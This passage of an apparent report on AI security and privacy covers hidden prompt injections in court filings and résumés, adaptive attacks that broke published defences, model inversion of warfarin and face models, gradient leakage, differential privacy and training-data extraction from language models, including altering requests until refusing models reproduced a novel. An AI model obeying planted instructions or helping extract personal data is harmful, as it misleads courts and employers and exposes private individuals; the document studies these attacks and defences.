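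None of these experiments covers benefits claims, and their results may not apply to them. A caseworker assesses each claim against a legal test instead of ranking claimants, so one person's hidden sentence need not harm anyone else's claim. The greater danger to a claimant might be an instruction that someone else, such as a hostile landlord, hides in a supporting letter.

### Court filings

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a worker's claim against an employer. Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, had flagged the text and alerted the judge, according to the court system's account in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*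 puts the fine at about $16,000. An article by OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar association, calls the ruling the country's first public precedent for punishing prompt injection.

The hidden text was an instruction to any AI to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents. The judge treated this as an attempt to manipulate the court's tool. But contesting the claim was the employer's job, so the claimant's lawyers may have hoped to weaken a reply that the employer's lawyer drafted with AI. The employer never replied, and the judge upheld part of the claim.

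In June the bar in the state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated hidden commands in another petition (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, has since backed treating prompt injection as a security risk that courts must manage (CNJ, 2026).

In July a man representing himself in a Connecticut court hid instructions in two filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The judge, Walter Spader, was reading on paper and noticed odd stretches of white space. The man continued to hide messages after a warning, and on 6 August the judge withdrew his right to file electronically. He can still file on paper, and his case continues. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, an analysis by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, notes that opposing lawyers now routinely run incoming documents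 through AI, so they were possible targets too.

The court used no AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have affected its decision. The man called the instructions an audit of the court's systems. The judge compared them to a party secretly communicating with a juror, and wrote that anything meant to influence a decision must be said openly, where the other side can respond (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*).

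Article 6 of the European Convention rests on the same principle. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a party had not seen observations that a lower court sent to the judges hearing his appeal. The Court held that the observations' actual effect on the judgment mattered little. Hidden text addressed to a judge's AI tool is also a submission that the opponent cannot answer. If the judge relied on the tool's distorted summary, the opponent would have a claim against the state. To prove it, they would need to know that the judge had used AI and to see what it produced.

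### How well defences hold

As with evasion, adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences against prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output for themselves. Some added warnings or markers to the input, and others trained the model on known attacks, put a separate detector in front of it or used a secret check.

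The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using programs that repeatedly proposed a text, measured how well it worked and revised it. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences that added markers or repeated the user's request had let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The most resistant detector failed 71 per cent of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced.

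These are worst-case results. The attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how well each attempt worked, whereas a job applicant submits one résumé and hears nothing for weeks. Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised attacks among their real résumés, so a simple filter may stop many of the attacks applicants use today.

Not all filters work well, however. Zhang and colleagues also tried three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87 but wrongly flagged roughly 9,600 other résumés. Their own detector did much better because it examined how the text looked on the page, and it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. But it also wrongly flagged some résumés for things like decorative text and leftovers from file conversion, so an employer who automatically rejected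 everyone it flagged would reject some honest applicants.

A different approach assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model and limits what the system can do afterwards. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had the software plan its steps from the user's request before it read any untrusted text. A document could then supply information, such as a date, but could not add a step. Separate rules controlled where private data could go. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with guaranteed security, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked this way. A rule against sending internal data to unapproved servers could have stopped the EchoLeak theft, however the email was worded.

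Limiting an AI tool's actions helps much less when its only job is to give an opinion. A résumé has to influence the applicant's ranking, and a legal filing has to influence the summary a judge reads, so no rule can just block that influence. An employer or court could instead give the model only what a person can see, for example by converting each page to an image and reading the text from that. This would remove white text but not a visible sentence addressed to the AI. In court, the other side could read that sentence and object, but job applicants never see each other's résumés, so only the recruiter could notice it.

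## Genes and faces inferred from trained models

In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a model's outputs or parameters to infer private facts about people, without changing how the model behaves. Researchers have used this method to infer part of a patient's genetic make-up from a drug dose and to reconstruct a face from a name.

### A gene inferred from a dose

Warfarin is a blood thinner that helps prevent strokes. The right dose varies about ten-fold between patients, according to *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, an appraisal of models that predict warfarin doses. Too little leaves a patient at risk of clots, and too much can cause serious bleeding. Variants of one gene, VKORC1, explain about 27 per cent of the variation in dose (*Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*). Researchers have therefore trained models that recommend a dose from a patient's genes, age, height,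 weight and other medicines.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, turned such a model around. Their attacker can run the model and knows a patient's usual dose and some basic facts, but not the patient's genotype, the pair of gene variants inherited from the parents. The attacker enters each possible genotype in turn and checks how close the recommended dose comes to the real one. Bayes' rule combines this with how common each genotype is:

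P(g | d) = P(g) · P(d | g) / Σ P(h) · P(d | h)

Here g is a genotype, d is the patient's dose, and the sum runs over every possible genotype h. Suppose a 70-year-old man takes 20 mg a week. The attacker runs the model three times with his age, height and weight, and assumes the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. All the numbers are invented.

| Genotype | Share of patients, P(g) | Dose the model recommends | Relative likelihood of a 20 mg dose | Share × likelihood | Probability after the attack |
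|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 40 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 | 9% |
| A/G | 34% | 30 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 37% |
| A/A | 30% | 20 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 54% |

The attacker would guess A/A, the least likely genotype before the attack. If the attacker doesn't know the man's weight, the method adds up the results for every possible weight, counting each according to how common that weight is.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained their model on 2,644 patients from an international research dataset. The attack inferred the VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common genotype. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common genotype, which is right 75 per cent of the time.

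The attack also worked slightly better on patients in the training data than on other patients, by about 3 percentage points for VKORC1. The difference persisted when the team divided the patients in 100 other ways. So most of the attack's success came from the general link between gene and dose, and a small part from the training patients' own records.

### A face reconstructed from a name

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to face recognition. A model that recognises employees has one output for each name. The attacker picks a name, y, starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels until the model is confident that it shows that person:

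minimise over x: loss(f_θ(x), y)

The calculation resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the image x doesn't have to stay close to a real photograph. The calculation requires white-box access.

The method recovered small grey faces from simple models, but it works badly on deep networks trained on colour photographs. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and a deep network can assign high confidence to many of them. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ten reconstruction attacks, adds that the result depends heavily on the starting image.

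Since 2020, attackers in these experiments have usually searched within an image generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic face. They train it on public photographs of other people and then adjust z instead of the pixels:

minimise over z: loss(f_θ(G(z)), y)

Every candidate is now a plausible face, and the target model's confidence steers the search towards the right one. Peng and colleagues found another reason why this works. The gradient with respect to the pixels is mostly noise, and the chain rule filters it:

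∇_z loss = Jᵀ · ∇ₓ loss

J records how each pixel changes when each number in z changes. Multiplying the gradient by the transpose, Jᵀ, discards every part of it that leads away from images the generator G can produce. In ordinary models, little of the gradient remains. For a generator with 512 adjustable numbers and an image with 150,528 colour values, a random direction would overlap with the directions in which the generator can change the image by about √(512/150,528), or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradients that Peng and colleagues measured overlapped only slightly more than random directions. When the team trained models to increase this overlap, the models became easier to invert.

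*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the image produced by model inversion as a class representative, which has the features typical of everything under one label. It is not a copy of a training photograph. It can look like a particular person if the label is that person's name, but an image for the label "pneumonia" blends the scans of many patients and probably identifies none of them.

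### What counts as a successful reconstruction

Researchers usually test a reconstructed face with a second network, the evaluator, which they train separately to recognise the same people. They count the attack as a success if the evaluator's top prediction is the target. Training an evaluator takes genuine photographs of the targets, which a real attacker lacks, so the attacker may be unable to tell a good reconstruction from a bad one.

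An evaluator can also mislead researchers, because networks recognise faces partly by faint pixel patterns that people cannot see. A reconstruction may reproduce those patterns and pass the test without looking like the target to a person, or it may show a recognisable face but fail because it lacks the patterns. People cannot easily replace the evaluator. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, a proposal for testing military image classifiers, that reconstructions can be hard to interpret and that judgements of them are subjective.

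A reconstruction might also fail only because the attacker searched badly. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested this possibility in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, using nine published defences, three models trained in standard ways and an undefended model. Earlier studies had attacked most defences with one fixed program, even when the defence worked by weakening the gradient the program relied on. Smith and colleagues replaced the program's loss function and made its initial steps ten times as large. In some runs, the new loss function kept a usable gradient when the model was already confident. They left the generator and the target models unchanged.

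The table shows results for one network design on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each percentage is the share of reconstructions that the usual evaluator matched to the target.

| Defence | Usual attack | Strongest attack tried | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 1.18 times |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 1.16 times |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 2.18 times |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 3.04 times |
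| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.59 times |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | None |

Leakage rose most for the defences reported to protect privacy best. A model with Trap-MID leaked more under the new attack than an undefended model had under the old one. The increase depends on the data. On CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, the rate for NegLS rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent. All these figures are minimums, since a better attack might recover more.

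### Robustness against privacy

AT-AT resisted model inversion because its inventors deliberately trained the model to rely on patterns that people cannot see. This also makes the model easy to fool with adversarial examples, so Smith and colleagues treat it as a research tool rather than a practical defence. AT-AT fits the trend they found across the other models, which tended to leak more of their training faces the better they resisted adversarial examples.

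The likely explanation is that adversarial training pushes a model to rely on visible features, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, instead of the faint pixel patterns that adversarial examples exploit. An image generator can draw those visible features. When Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients of adversarially trained models, they could make out eyes, noses and the outlines of faces.

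Torp and colleagues had earlier found this link in three defences and expected it to fail for many others. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the same three defences and an undefended model, then used it to predict leakage in other models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the formula scored 0.598 with the usual attack and evaluator. It scored 0.740 with the stronger attacks and an evaluator that had undergone adversarial training.

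The result depends heavily on the choice of evaluator. In the usual attack on FaceScrub, the ordinary evaluator recognised 82.3 per cent of faces from the undefended model and 43.0 per cent from a model with strong adversarial training, so adversarial training seemed to protect privacy. The adversarially trained evaluator recognised 46.3 and 90.1 per cent of the same images respectively, which reverses the conclusion. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as definitive. An evaluator may simply do best on images from models trained in the same way as itself, and a test with human judges would help to settle whether the faces are recognisable.

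Other ways of making a model robust may help privacy. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among noisy copies of an image. Their attacker saw only the model's final answers, and tried to work out which way to adjust an image by checking which small changes altered those answers. Smoothing hides most of these effects, and it cut the attack's success rate from 73 to 4 per cent. With milder smoothing, the attack still worked 21 per cent of the time, and the model kept an accuracy of 98.4 per cent.

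The two results are compatible because smoothing limits what an outsider can learn by querying the model, while adversarial training changes the model's parameters, which Smith's attacker could read. Smoothing would probably give little protection against someone who stole the model file, who could run the model without it. A police force that adopts adversarial training against printed glasses should therefore guard its model file more carefully, because the file may reveal more about the people the model was trained to recognise.

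### Records rebuilt from shared gradients

Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' records can train a model together, as the banks in an earlier example did. Each hospital keeps its records and sends the central server only a gradient calculated from them, but that gradient can reveal what the records contain.

A simple model shows how. Suppose it predicts a dose by multiplying each fact about a patient by a weight and adding a constant, b:

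s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If a hospital calculates the gradient from one patient, the gradient for each weight is r · xᵢ and the gradient for the constant is r, where xᵢ is the patient's value for that feature and r depends on how wrong the prediction was. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to get xᵢ. If the constant's gradient is −4, the gradient for age is −280 and the gradient for "has the A/A genotype" is −4, then the patient is 70 years old and has that genotype.

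For deeper networks, Wen and colleagues describe an attack called Deep Leakage. The attacker invents a record and a label, x′ and y′, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the real gradient, g:

minimise over x′ and y′: | ∇_θ loss(f_θ(x′), y′) − g |²

This attack can reconstruct an individual record, unlike inversion of a finished face recogniser. In a related attack, the attacker compares a model's answers before and after an update to work out which new records caused the difference.

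A hospital can make such attacks harder by computing each gradient from many patients' records. In the simple model, dividing would then give only a weighted average of the patients' ages. The hospital can also add noise, or encrypt its contribution so that the server sees only the total from all hospitals. Without such measures, a hospital that joined the project because it could not lawfully share records might still disclose them.

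### Does a correlation invade anyone's privacy?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argues in his post *Statistical inference considered harmful* that learning a fact about a population does not breach the privacy of one person in it. Shmatikov (2017) recommended the post in lecture slides alongside the warfarin attack. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, using the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is higher. They argue that if this inference breached his privacy, science itself would be a privacy attack.

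*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) supports the objection. It observes that a correlation applies to everyone in the population, so a model that reveals one would "breach" the privacy even of people whose data the developer never used and whom the developer had never heard of. A developer could prevent this only by building a useless model.

Some evidence supports McSherry. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared several black-box attacks with imputation, which fills in a missing value from known correlations without using the model. On two datasets, including one of hospital records, imputation did better than three of the attacks and about as well as the best one. The warfarin study did not make quite this comparison, because its 36 per cent baseline ignored everything about the patient. VKORC1 variants are much more common in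 some populations than in others, so an attacker who knew only a patient's race could have beaten that baseline without the model.

But an attacker may learn the correlation only from a model. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) accepts that correlations can be a privacy problem in that case, but does not examine it. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, go further and argue that an accurate inference from other people's records could disclose private information. An insurer who correctly infers a patient's genotype can raise her premium whether or not her record was in the dataset.

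The objection's strength depends on the attack. It applies to most of what the warfarin attacker learned, but not to the extra accuracy on patients in the training data. It is much weaker against face reconstruction, because an attacker cannot work out what a named person looks like from facts about the population, and the model could learn that only from the person's own photographs. It does not apply when a hospital's gradient reveals a patient's record.

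### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts this distinction into mathematics. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the problem with comparing what an attacker believes before and after seeing a model: anything the attacker learns, including that smoking causes cancer, counts as a violation. Differential privacy instead compares two worlds that differ only in one person's record. A training method K that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

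Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Under ε-differential privacy, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on that person. If an attacker initially thinks a patient's record is equally likely to have been in the data or not, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the finished model can make the attacker at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure either way.

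| ε | e^ε | Most certain the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 485 million | Almost 100% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it guarantees almost no protection when ε is 20.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise. In the most common method for neural networks, they cap the size of each record's gradient and add random numbers during training, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. They can also train a model normally and then add noise to its parameters. More noise means a smaller ε and, for a given method and amount of data, less accurate predictions. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, adding noise during training protected the face recogniser about as well as smoothing did only when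 its accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent under smoothing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since differential privacy is meant to hide single records, not a person's typical appearance.

### What noise can cost a patient

Errors in a warfarin dose can kill, so Fredrikson and colleagues examined how differential privacy would affect patients' health. They simulated a 90-day clinical trial with a mathematical model of how the blood responds to the drug. Some simulated patients started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, some on a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and some on a dose from a differentially private one. Simulated doctors then adjusted the doses at regular check-ups, as real doctors do.

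Private models of the same type as the original protected the patients' genotypes fairly well when ε was 1 or below. At an ε of 1, the attack was right only about 5 percentage points more often than simple guessing, and it was no more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. But when ε was 5 or below, patients dosed using these models had a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death than on the fixed dose, which uses no genetic information. The risk of death was up to 1.26 times as high. The private models improved on the fixed dose only when ε was 20 or more, where they gave little privacy.

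Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, showed that much of this harm came from the method of adding noise. They used the same patients' data, but limited the size of the model's parameters during training and then added noise to the result. The models were accurate even at an ε of 0.1, and in the same kind of simulation, patients had a much lower risk of death, bleeding and stroke than with the old method.

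The improvement also made the model easier to invert. The table compares the two methods at an ε of 0.2. The figures for the new method come from an idealised version, and a practical version did nearly as well.

| Method | Average squared error in the dose | Genotypes the attacker guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the loss function (2014) | 22.57 | 35% |
| Noise added to the parameters (2015) | 1.82 | 45% |

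With the older method, the attacker did no better than someone who always guessed the most common genotype, but only because the method made the model almost useless. The gap between the methods shrank at larger values of ε. Wu and colleagues explain that differential privacy is a property of the training process, while inversion exploits the finished model. An accurate warfarin model has to reflect the link between gene and dose, and an attacker can use that link to infer the gene from the dose.

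More data does not solve the problem, because a larger dataset needs less noise for the same ε. When the team increased the share of the data they used from 10 to 90 per cent at an ε of 0.5, the doses became more accurate, but the attack's success also rose from 36 to 40 per cent. This fits McSherry's view that the remaining risk comes from a fact about the population and not a leak from any one record. That distinction may not reassure a patient who wants to keep her genotype from her employer.

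### Genes, health and identity

In *Knowledge, Attitude, and Perceptions of Pharmacists and Pharmacy Students towards Pharmacogenomics*, a survey in Zimbabwe, 92 per cent of respondents worried that unauthorised people might get hold of patients' genetic test results, and the same share worried about discrimination by employers and insurers. Genetic information is unusually sensitive because people can't change it and have it in common with their relatives, so an inference about a father also reveals something about his daughter.

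Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects such information. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police had violated it by keeping the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. The Court was also concerned that the authorities could infer a person's ethnic origin from a DNA profile. That suggests it would take inferences seriously, but the profiles in that case came from the applicants' own bodies. It is less certain whether Article 8 also covers a probable genotype calculated from a dose and other people's records.

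EU data protection law gives extra protection to genetic data, health data and biometric data used to identify someone. In *OT* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. In that case, a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an insurer who ran the warfarin attack on a named customer would probably be processing genetic data. At 58 per cent accuracy, the insurer would misjudge about four customers in ten and could charge some of them more for a gene variant they do not have. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine (1997) forbids discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage in the states that have ratified it.

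A reconstructed face can identify someone whose name the attacker never had. Suppose an HIV clinic checks in patients with a face recognition model that lists them only by number. A thief who copies the model could reconstruct a face for each number and search for it on social media. If the reconstructions are good enough, the thief learns who the patients are and, from the type of clinic, something about their health. Patients can't change their faces as they could a stolen password. In *I v. Finland*, the case of the hospital that failed to protect a patient's records, the Court expected practical and effective protection against unauthorised access. A public clinic that locked away its photographs but left the model on an open server would find it hard to show that it had provided such protection.

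The example is invented, and these studies used research datasets and celebrity photographs, not the files of a working clinic. The warfarin attack requires less access than face reconstruction, because researchers often publish dosing models in medical journals while keeping the patients' records private. The attacker still needs the patient's dose, which is private, though a relative, carer or pharmacist may know it.

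Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that strictly controlling who can use a model may be the best answer when accuracy and privacy fundamentally conflict. A hospital could log each use and let only prescribing doctors run the model. This would not help with models already published, and it would make it harder for other researchers to check whether the doses are safe. Requiring consent would not solve the problem either, because researchers can learn the same correlation from thousands of other patients even if one refuses to let them use her record.

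## Personal data recovered from language models

A language model can reproduce a person's phone number exactly, whereas a face reconstructed from a model is at best a likeness. Researchers have recovered names, addresses and phone numbers from language models. European authorities disagree about whether a model that can reproduce such details itself contains personal data, and the answer affects what people can require a developer to show them, correct or delete.

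### Why a model stores some passages

Most passages leave only a faint trace in a model. But training lowers the loss on every passage, and the surest way to lower it is to give each token a high probability once the earlier tokens have appeared. Researchers speak of memorisation when the parameters encode a passage so closely that the model can reproduce it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe the usual test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The chance of an exact copy is the product of 50 probabilities:

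P(copy) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the model copies the passage about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 0.99, it does so 61 per cent of the time. A small increase in each token's probability can therefore make a passage easy to recover.

Language models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data, because every copy adjusts the parameters in the same direction. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Larger models also memorise more, since they have more capacity to spare for details. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) found that memorisation rose steadily with the logarithm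 of both model size and number of copies. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found the same effect of size in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, presumably because the web contains more copies of *Gatsby*. Private details can also be repeated online, such as a small business owner's home address that appears at the bottom of every page of a website.

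### Recovering, detecting and guessing

Suppose a woman posted her new address in an online forum for people with epilepsy. Training-data extraction would get a model to reproduce the post, including her address. Membership inference would show only that the post was in the training data.

A stranger could also give a model someone's posts and ask it to guess where that person lives. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab and colleagues tested this on real Reddit profiles, and the best model's first guess about attributes such as location, income and sex was right up to 85 per cent of the time. A model can make these guesses without having been trained on the person's posts, so removing them from the training data would not prevent it.

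The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that fills in a blanked-out personal detail using the text before and after it. If a court publishes a judgment without the parties' names, a model trained on newspaper reports of the case might restore them. The person asking could not easily tell whether the model had memorised the names or invented plausible ones.

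### From GPT-2 to whole novels

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used it to generate hundreds of thousands of texts and looked for memorized training data among those with low perplexity, meaning the model could predict them easily. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so one of their remedies was to compare the model's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. A string of random characters is hard to compress, so a model that predicts it confidently was probably trained on it.

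The team checked 1,800 candidates and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 included the names of individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One string of 87 random-looking characters appeared in only one training document, where it occurred ten times.

GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, whereas ChatGPT had undergone post-training to make it answer as an assistant. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a simple request that made ChatGPT stop answering as an assistant and emit training data 150 times as often as usual. For about 200 US dollars, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, verified against a large collection of web text. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal details,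 such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. That rate applies only under attack, but the result means that post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and repeated the request for as long as it complied. Two models refused at first, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows the best run for the first *Harry Potter* novel. The score counts only long passages that match the book almost exactly.

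| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests before the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These are extreme cases. The team mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. The web also holds far more copies of *Harry Potter* than of anyone's address, and companies have since replaced these models. Still, the experiment shows that a commercial model's safeguards may not stop it from reproducing a long text, which could be a memoir or a court judgment about real people.

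Tests for exact copies can also understate the risk. For one passage, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* estimated a zero chance of an exact copy but an 86 per cent chance of a copy with at most five small edits. A slightly reworded sentence about someone's illness can disclose as much as the original, although a phone number with one wrong digit no longer reaches the right person.

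### Testing whether a record was used

A low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it, but is weak evidence by itself. A standard appointment letter is easy to predict even if the model was not trained on it, and an unusual medical note may remain hard to predict even after the model has trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that attacks using one threshold for all records confuse these two cases.

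The likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues developed in 2022, therefore judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and notes the loss that each gives it. The attacker then compares how probable the target model's loss would be in either case:

Λ = p(loss | record was in the training data) / p(loss | record was not)

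Suppose a patient's letter has an average loss of 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.6 in models trained without it, and both sets of losses follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the target model's loss is 2.0, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 7.4, meaning that this loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the model was trained on the letter. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the loss identifies more of the letters that were in the training data, at the same rate of false alarms, than a test based on this ratio. But if only one letter in 100 was in the training data, a ratio of 7.4 raises the probability that the patient's letter was included from 1 per cent to only 7 per cent.

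For the same reason, researchers judge attacks by how many members they find at a very low false-positive rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients were in a training set. An attack that flags 60 per cent of members and 10 per cent of everyone else identifies 60 people correctly and 990 wrongly. An attack that flags 20 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of everyone else identifies 20 correctly and about 10 wrongly. The second attack finds fewer members, but an insurer or blackmailer could act on its results. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that the likelihood ratio attack is still the standard for this kind of precision, but may require hundreds of reference models.

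Training reference models is feasible for a small classifier but practically impossible for a leading language model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested the attack on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member (an example from the training data) above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Attacks that need no reference models, and therefore less compute, had done little better than chance in earlier research.

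The likely reason is that a large model is trained on most records only once, among billions of others. If the average losses in the example were 2.55 and 2.6, a loss of 2.55 would give a ratio of only 1.01. This weak signal protects most people from an attacker but also leaves them without evidence against a developer. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data, because an outsider has no comparable model trained without the data and so cannot measure the false-positive rate. A long passage extracted from the model is much stronger evidence.

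### Is the model itself personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The GDPR plainly covers a training set full of names, but it is less clear whether it covers the parameters of a model trained on it.

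In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued that a model counts as personal data if it is open to inversion or membership inference. They compared such a model to pseudonymised data, such as hospital records that use code numbers instead of names. These records remain personal data because someone with the key can reconnect them to patients. Similarly, someone who holds other facts about a person can use them to extract that person's data from the model. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had accepted that data can be personal even if a different party holds the extra information needed to identify someone.

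They also saw problems with their own argument, because it would make people's rights depend on whether a model happened to have a security flaw and would not cover a harmful model without one. *Governing machine learning models*, a reply, rejects the presumption that models are personal data and criticises courts for interpreting the term too broadly.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that the name "Mia Müller" enters a model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to her, and that the parameters record only how these fragments tend to follow one another. The commissioner added that extraction attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal, so no one is reasonably likely to use them.

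The argument that models store only fragments of text would also rule out personal data in books, since their letters all occur in other books. The order of the pieces identifies Mia Müller, and when a model has memorised a passage about her, its parameters make that order almost certain. The argument that extraction takes too much effort is more serious. Hamburg points out that the 200 dollars spent on the ChatGPT experiment excluded the researchers' time, their expertise and the work of checking results against nine terabytes of text. But a stalker who extracts a phone number can check it by calling. Ahmed's team later got two commercial models to output most of a novel simply by asking for it.

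Other German authorities were more cautious. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg regulator considers that people may be identifiable from data in numerical code. The federal commissioner acknowledged that language models can reproduce personal information word for word (BfDI, 2025).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if, for every person in that data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider people who might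 gain access without permission, and should expect more resistance to attack from a public model than from one that only a company's staff can use. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

This test is strict because a model fails it if even one person's address can be recovered. A large model trained on the open web would probably fail. The opinion also places the burden of proof on the developer, who may breach the GDPR merely by lacking documents that show the anonymisation is effective.

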